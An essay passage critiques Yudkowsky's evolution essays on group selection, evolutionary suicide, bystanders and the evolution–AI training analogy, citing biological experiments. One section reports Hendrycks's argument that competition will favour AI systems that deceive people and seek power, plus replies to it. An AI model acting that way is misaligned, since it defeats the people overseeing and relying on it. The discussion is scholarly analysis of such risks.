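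So Yudkowsky misreports the paper he cites. Cannibalism probably helped to keep some of the small groups small, but the chart does not show adults eating eggs and larvae, and the 1976 paper does not support the detail about females. He also cannot say that breeding did not fall, since Wade included changes in fecundity among the causes. A beetle may lay fewer eggs because it is in poor health, which is not what Wynne-Edwards had in mind, but it still leaves fewer young.

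Yudkowsky meant the beetles to illustrate a mistake in reasoning. The group selectionists began by picturing nature in harmony, looked for a process that would produce it, and never asked what else that process might produce. This criticism does not depend on what Wade's beetles did. Selection for small groups favours anything that makes groups small, and cannibalism is one possibility. Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001), in *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, describe strains of a related flour beetle that have kept high or low rates of cannibalism for more than two decades, and say that cannibalism can have dramatic effects on population size. But the essay presents the cannibal beetles as the experimental result that makes the group selectionists' error obvious, and the paper it cites does not contain that result.

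### Hens that killed each other

The animal breeder William Muir produced much clearer evidence on cannibalism, which in his experiment came from selection on individuals. The biologist David Sloan Wilson describes the experiment in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. Muir wanted hens that laid more eggs in shared cages. He bred one line from the best layer in each cage and another from every hen in the most productive cages. Choosing the best individuals lowered egg production, because the hens that outlaid their cagemates did so partly by attacking them. After six generations, the hens in that line were plucking and killing each other. Choosing the best cages raised production by 160 percent.

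Most of that gain came from hens living longer. In Muir's 1996 report, average survival over a year rose from 169 to 348 days, while eggs laid per living hen per day rose only from 0.52 to 0.68.

Selection has backfired in other species too. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000), a review of work on plants, insects and birds, mentions plants that evolved smaller leaf areas when experimenters selected individuals for large ones. In every study the review covers, group selection had an effect, often one as strong as that of individual selection. Wilson says that Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reported much the same conclusion at a symposium in 1997 and expected it to change biologists' minds, but it had almost no effect.

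Critics of the hen experiment call its result kin selection because the cagemates were siblings. Wilson answers that Muir used siblings in both methods, so kinship cannot explain the difference between them. This is true, but relatedness can still make group selection much more effective. Muir and colleagues selected Japanese quail for weight at 43 days, housing them either with half-siblings or with unrelated birds. They chose breeders in both cases with the same statistical method, which used the performance of each bird's relatives and so gave weight to group performance only when relatives shared a cage. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family groups and by 0.13 grams in the others, and fewer birds died in the family groups.

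Wilson's better argument is that real groups can diverge much further than the groups in simulations like the one Yudkowsky cites. Those simulations usually assume a gene for altruism and a gene for selfishness, so groups differ only as much as their gene frequencies do. Wilson and his student William Swenson grew plants in pots inoculated with soil from one thoroughly blended source. The pots began with nearly identical microbes, yet some soon grew mats of algae and others did not. By repeatedly taking soil from under the largest or the smallest plants, they produced soils that made plants grow larger or smaller.

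### What Yudkowsky rejects

Yudkowsky does not deny that group selection works in a laboratory, but he doubts that in nature it is strong and persistent enough to build complex adaptations that require large sacrifices from individuals. He makes exceptions for groups with some form of enforcement, such as reciprocal help, cell walls, or the genetic identity of the cells in a body. He is criticizing the "old-style" theory, which included none of these. When the economist Barkley Rosser objected in the comments that mathematical geneticists defend selection at several levels, Yudkowsky asked how they could do anything else, since the equation behind it is a tautology.

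Muir's hen experiment does not refute this narrower claim, because the experimenter chose the winning cages and prevented hens from moving between them. Nobody does this for wild animals. Goldsby and colleagues tested how much migration matters, using self-replicating computer programs in 400 competing groups. Programs gained most by doing the task with the highest reward, while groups gained by having members who did all five tasks. With no migration, the groups evolved to perform an average of 4.51 tasks. When 5 percent of offspring moved to another group, the average fell to 2.99, and at 20 percent it was 2.05. Slow turnover of groups, which Sinervo counts as a serious objection, had less effect. Making competitions between groups ten times rarer reduced the average only from 4.71 to 3.85.

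Biologists still disagree about how much group selection matters in nature. Part of the disagreement is about how to describe selection, because accounts based on relatedness and accounts based on groups often describe the same change in gene frequencies. The factual disagreement is about how often wild populations meet the conditions for group selection. Muir and colleagues write that most biologists think classical group selection, in which whole groups die out or reproduce, is unlikely to produce cooperation. They also infer from their quail that a milder form, which depends on both an animal's own performance and that of its group, may often be effective in nature.

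### Plants that fertilize themselves

Migration matters much less when the competing groups are species, because species exchange few or no genes. A commenter made this point on LessWrong in 2010 under *Group Selection Update*, a post that presented a paper on nightshades as evidence for group selection. The commenter said the paper was about species selection, which is far less controversial.

The paper, by Emma Goldberg and colleagues, had just appeared in *Science*. Many plants in the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and tobacco, reject their own pollen. Mutations often destroy this ability, and an allele that allows self-fertilization has a large advantage. A plant that only crosses with others passes on, on average, one gene copy through each of its own seeds and one through the pollen that fertilizes another plant's seed. A self-fertilizing plant passes on two copies through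 its own seed and can still pass on one through pollen. It therefore passes on three copies for every two from a plant that only crosses, so self-fertilization should spread unless inbred seedlings do very badly.

Goldberg and colleagues used the family's evolutionary tree to compare self-compatible species, which can fertilize themselves, with species that reject their own pollen. They estimated that the self-compatible species split into new species more often but died out more often still. Species that reject their own pollen remain common because they multiply faster overall, even though individual selection keeps turning some of them into self-fertilizers.

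Estimating extinction rates from living species is difficult. Goldberg and Daniel Rabosky showed in 2015 that the type of model she had used often links a trait to the formation of species when the trait has no effect. In 2019 William Freyman and Sebastian Höhna applied a model designed to avoid this error to the evening primrose family, and again found more extinction among self-compatible lineages. Lineages that lost the ability to reject their own pollen went through a burst of new species, then declined after several million years.

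This is the best evidence that lineages in nature evolve toward extinction, and the delay is far longer than in any of Yudkowsky's examples. But species selection replaced the self-fertilizers with other species rather than saving them.

### Bacteria that cheat, and cells that do not

Yudkowsky was unsure whether anyone had ever observed a disease evolving to extinction. In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer had already observed this in populations of *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that causes no disease. When it starves, its cells gather into a mound in which some turn into hardy spores and many others die. Cheating strains produce more than their share of spores in a mixed mound but few or none on their own. Fiegna and Velicer put mixtures of cheaters and ordinary cells through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. Some cheaters persisted without doing much harm, some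 died out and left the ordinary cells alive, and some spread until the whole population was extinct. In 2006 the same laboratory reported that a new mutation in a cheater had restored its ability to make spores as its population was collapsing.

A contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils comes closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Its cells spread when the animals bite each other, and since the 1990s it has killed most of the devils in many areas. If it killed them all, it would die with them, but its spread has slowed.

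Almost all ordinary cancers evolve to extinction. Goldsby and colleagues list cancer among the problems that arise when selection within a group overrides selection between groups. A mutant cell that divides without restraint leaves more descendants than its neighbours until the tumour kills the body they all depend on. Animals nevertheless keep trillions of cells cooperating for decades, mainly because a body grows from one fertilized egg. Apart from new mutations, its cells are genetically identical, so FST is 1 and selection favours a sacrifice whenever it helps other cells more than it harms the cell that makes it. Most of the cells also cannot become sperm or eggs, so a skin cell that cheats leaves no descendants that outlive the body.

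Bodies also have defences against damaged cells. These cells stop dividing or kill themselves, often under the control of a gene called *TP53*, and immune cells destroy some of those that keep dividing. A cell that kills itself does what the Frodo gene makes its carrier do, but selection favours the cell's sacrifice because the sperm or eggs it helps to protect carry the same gene. Elephants, which have far more cells than people and live for decades, have about twenty copies of *TP53*. These defences weaken with age, and selection does little to prolong them after an animal stops breeding, which is when most human cancers appear.

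## What rationalist writers took from the essays

### Bystanders

*Evolving to Extinction* also applies its argument to the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help someone in trouble when others are present. Yudkowsky guesses that even if hunter-gatherers were related closely enough for selection to favour helping a neighbour, a "genetic arms race" might have favoured whoever stepped forward last. He writes that humanity now faces several threats to its survival, that few people are stepping forward, and that the species "may be finishing up the process" of evolving to extinction.

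His figures come from an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Each student sat alone in a room and talked to the others over an intercom. One of the voices, a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

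Yudkowsky writes that five bystanders helped the victim 31 percent of the time, but 31 percent is the chance that one particular student acted. If five students had really been there and acted independently, the chance that at least one would have gone for help is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent, so the victim would have been about as safe as with a lone bystander.

Security camera footage points to the same conclusion. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues published a study of 219 public conflicts filmed in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present. These results give little support to the idea that crowds fail to help people in danger, though a street fight is a different emergency from a seizure.

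The arms race would also stop before everyone waited. Suppose that each of n bystanders loses b if nobody helps, and that helping costs c. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Waiting and helping pay equally well when each bystander waits with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), so the chance that nobody helps is

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If helping means giving up a fifth of what is at stake, the chance that nobody helps is 4 percent with two bystanders and 13 percent with five, and it never exceeds 20 percent. Helping becomes more advantageous as helpers become rarer, just as having sons does in Fisher's argument as males become rarer. But the formula assumes that one helper is enough. A threat to the whole species may require thousands, and then one person's effort hardly changes that person's own chance of survival, which is much closer to the situation of the Frodo gene.

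If humanity died out because too few people acted, it would have evolved to extinction only if reluctance to step forward is partly heritable, if it spread because reluctant people left more copies of their genes, and if humanity would have survived without it. Yudkowsky describes the arms race as speculation and gives no evidence for any of these conditions. People may instead learn to wait for others, or misjudge the danger. If all three conditions held, this would be a delayed extinction like the one in his ice-age example, because the trait would have done little harm in small tribes and become fatal once people could build weapons that threaten everyone.

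### A process that does not share our wishes

Yudkowsky used the evolution essays mainly to warn against expecting a mindless process to produce what people would like. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* ends by recommending evolutionary biology as training for thinking about other "weird mindish processes that do not work like you do". A reader asked in the comments whether his audience was now ready for him to start talking about AI.

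A month after "Evolving to Extinction", Yudkowsky's *Fake Fake Utility Functions* used the group selectionists as a warning to people who had a simple goal in mind for a superintelligence. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) attributed the group selectionists' mistake to the order in which people search for solutions. They think first of the options they like, such as foxes having small litters, but natural selection does not favor solutions because people like them.

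One reader objected that Yudkowsky was too optimistic about humans, who have often met shortages by enslaving their neighbours. He replied that he had said only that such ugly solutions had not occurred to the group selectionists, not that no human would think of them. Another reader found the essay terrifying, because if everyone has this bias, nobody can be trusted to build a safe AI. Yudkowsky answered that engineers have biases too, but their bridges stay up because they can calculate loads. He wanted a mathematics of AI that allowed equally precise predictions, and thought people's vague arguments that their own designs would be friendly were worthless until it existed.

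*Evolving to Extinction* supports this lesson well. A driving Y chromosome, which makes its carriers father only sons, spreads at the same rate whether or not the species will survive it. This is evidence that natural selection operates without regard to the species' survival, but it doesn't show how other processes will behave.

Carlsmith uses the term "deep atheism" for a fundamental mistrust of nature, and of intelligence as such, that he finds in Yudkowsky's writing. Deep atheists give up a benevolent God, as ordinary atheists do, but also stop relying on traditions, teachers, institutions and their own parents. Carlsmith distinguishes a willingness to believe whatever the evidence shows, however horrible, from a set of factual claims about how far particular things deserve trust. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two.

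Being willing to follow evidence doesn't settle the factual claims, since someone who looks honestly may find that a parent or an institution is reliable. Carlsmith also cites the writer Kaj Sotala's point that vigilance uses up resources, so the mere possibility of danger cannot justify it. I think that logic is right. Starving elephants and parasitic wasps are good reasons to distrust natural selection, but distrusting an AI requires separate evidence.

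### What wins locally can ruin the whole

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known rationalist essay on self-defeating competition, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He uses the name Moloch, after a god to whom people sacrificed their children, for competition that forces everyone to give up something they value. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Pollution from each farm without a filter costs every farm, itself included, $1 a month, and running a filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms run filters, each earns $700. An owner who disconnects his filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. If all the owners disconnect their filters, they all earn nothing.

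Pollution damages all the farms equally, so it puts the polluter at no disadvantage, as with the beetles that foul their own field. Alexander's essay links to *An Alien God* and, like *Evolving to Extinction*, uses the example of a cancer cell that outcompetes its neighbours until the body dies.

Alexander's remedy is to put something above the competition, ideally a superintelligence with human values. Robin Hanson disagrees in *Earth: A Status Report*, which he wrote after the philosopher Agnes Callard asked him about Alexander's essay. He argues that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust solution to "system rot and suicide", and that a world government might rot too. The nightshades partly support his view, since species that reject their own pollen persist by outlasting the self-fertilizers. But this kind of competition works by letting the losers die out,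 so it needs many separate competitors, and humanity is increasingly a single one.

Alexander's *Studies on Slack* (2020), which links to *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, is more favourable to moderate competition. He imagines eyeless animals that need several mutations to see, and each mutation uses energy. Animals with half an eye lose to eyeless ones when competition is fierce, but they may survive long enough to acquire the remaining mutations if it eases for a while. He also describes bodies and firms, which compete fiercely with one another while limiting competition among their own cells or employees.

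Other writers have applied the idea to whole civilizations. In *The Darwinian Trap* (2024), the Swedish entrepreneur Kristian Rönn uses the term "Darwinian demons" for selection pressures that reward harmful behaviour, such as overfishing and arms races. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 LessWrong post, goes further and proposes an "extinctive pressure" that makes extinction the default for every civilization, whatever the particular threat. Its thought experiment involves a monster that will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity unless people cooperate and spend a large but affordable sum to stop it.

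*Evolving to Extinction* shows that such outcomes are possible, but it doesn't show that they are the default. Whether a driving Y chromosome destroys a population depends on suppressors, migration and how many young a female can raise. A claim about all civilizations needs similar details, and we can observe only one civilization.

### What selection rewards and what animals want

Yudkowsky posted *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* five days before *Evolving to Extinction*. Its title contrasts an animal that acts on habits its genes gave it with one that tries to spread its genes. People like sugar and fat because ancestors who liked them left more descendants, and people still like these foods even when cheeseburgers make them ill.

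*Thou Art Godshatter*, posted two days later, explains why selection could not have made people want fitness itself. People have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and the modern concept of fitness is even subtler. For example, a sister counts as half related, even though chimpanzees share about 95 percent of human genes. This is because relatedness depends on the gene variants that differ between people, and she has an even chance of sharing any one of them. Selection instead produced many separate desires that happened to lead to descendants.

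Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on this lesson. They argue that training an AI to behave in a certain way may leave it with desires that matched that behaviour only during training. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sugar because it provided calories, but that taste has led them to invent sweeteners with none.

*Evolving to Extinction* does not support this argument. A driving Y leaves more copies of itself, which is exactly what selection rewards. The species suffers because its survival was never part of the reward. In the sugar example, the desire no longer matches the reward. AI researchers make a similar distinction between outer alignment, training a system towards the right objective, and inner alignment, ensuring that the trained system actually pursues it. The essay concerns the outer problem, while the argument here from *If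 Anyone Builds It* relies on the inner one.

The essay does help with a later dispute about whether evolution aligned humans. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that it did so very well. Cannell measures success by how many copies exist of the genes that define humans, and finds that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. But all humans carry those genes, so he is measuring the size of the species, which selection does not track. The same objection applies to citing falling birth rates as proof that humans have abandoned evolution's goal. Better evidence is that few men try to have hundreds of children through sperm banks.

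A second dispute is about whether training resembles evolution at all. Selection keeps or discards random mutations according to how well whole organisms reproduce. Training usually calculates how to adjust each of a network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the network's error. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution shapes a genome, which only sets up a brain that then learns for itself, whereas training shapes the AI's network directly. He thinks training is more like a person's learning within one lifetime.

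The philosopher William MacAskill made a different objection in his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argued that AI developers are trying to make systems that behave well in new environments, whereas evolution was not trying to make animals that would pursue fitness in them. Developers can also test a system in many situations, including ones designed to expose bad behaviour, and can look inside it. These advantages help only if the tests and tools reveal the motives that matter. The human case shows that desires can differ from what was rewarded, but it cannot show how often they will differ under another method with someone checking the results.

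### What selection needs before it can build anything

Yudkowsky limited the reach of his own argument a day after posting it. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* replies to Perry Metzger, who had written that natural selection continues wherever competitors with limited resources can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asks how much selection there would be, and answers with an equation named after George Price:

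change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. For the beetles, each black gene copy has the value 1 and each brown copy has the value 0. The covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.1/1.005, or 0.0047, which is the rise in the black gene's frequency from 5 to 5.47 percent.

The equation also shows why replication and competition are not enough to produce much evolution. Yudkowsky imagines tiny machines that copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, and one with an inherited fault that cuts this to 999.99999 seconds. If each machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about 132 doublings would use up the mass of the Earth. By then the faster type would have increased its numbers relative to the slower type by less than one part in a million.

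Yudkowsky lists seven conditions for selection to produce complex adaptations. The entities must replicate, and they must vary substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. Their characteristics must stay correlated with how much they reproduce, and offspring must inherit those characteristics accurately over many generations. New individuals must often replace a large part of the population, and all this must continue through many rounds. Companies don't meet these conditions because a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. Bankruptcy removes some bad companies, but people designed most of what makes the others work.

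A commenter pointed out that selection can have serious effects without building anything complex. If one self-copying machine loses the circuit that makes it stop, its descendants could overrun everything after a single step of selection. This exception is important for *Evolving to Extinction* because the destructive genes it describes mostly need one mutation and a few dozen generations, so selection may wipe out a species even when it is too weak to build an eye.

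### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will shape AI because AI systems vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and companies and armies copy the most successful. He expects this competition to favour systems that deceive people and gain power, because they will spread at the expense of more restrained ones. He recommends designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what the systems can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

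Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that most AI development is closer to domestication, the process by which breeders made dogs gentler than wolves. In a shorter article of the same name, Boudry accepts that AI meets the minimum conditions for natural selection and that the market weeds out unsuccessful systems, but he denies that this is enough to make them selfish. He uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that separates typical Darwinian evolution from marginal cases by placing them along several scales, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

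The comparison with domestication is fair but less reassuring than it sounds. Muir bred from his best egg-laying hens and got hens that killed one another. Yudkowsky discussed that experiment in *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, three days after *Evolving to Extinction*, and compared it to the energy company Enron's practice of ranking employees against each other. A company that chooses AI systems by profit or test scores could likewise favour harmful behaviour that raises either one.

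Yudkowsky's seven conditions suggest that market selection would not build such behaviour from nothing, but developers supply complex designs and competition only has to choose among them. A few rounds could therefore be enough to favour a dangerous one. Hendrycks's conclusion depends less on whether AI development counts as evolution than on whether companies can detect dangerous designs and afford to reject them.

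### How much came from this essay

*Evolving to Extinction* is neither the most popular nor the most discussed essay in the group. LessWrong readers award points by voting, and one count of each essay's points and comments is below.

| Essay | Points | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *An Alien God* | 232 | 162 |
| *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* | 174 | 33 |
| *Evolving to Extinction* | 144 | 44 |
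| *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* | 123 | 89 |
| *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* | 114 | 32 |

Points measure approval by people who vote, so they are a rough guide to readership. Links are better evidence that people used the essays. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to *An Alien God*. Nearly a hundred link to *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, the latest from July 2026. These include *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, *Studies on Slack*, Carlsmith's essay and *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue about whether human evolution is a good guide to AI training.

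The influence of *Evolving to Extinction* itself is harder to trace. Rönn's book and *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* come closest to its theme, but the resemblance does not show that they took the idea from Yudkowsky. It could have come from Alexander, from the biologists' work on evolutionary suicide, or from Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes herders who ruin a shared pasture by each adding one more animal. Even Giles's *Evolution, bias and global risk* (2011), a LessWrong post filed under both the bystander effect and existential risk, links to *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*.

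Many people probably read the essay alongside others. It is a chapter of the book, and the Alignment Forum's page *Evolution As Alien God* lists it after *An Alien God* and *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*.
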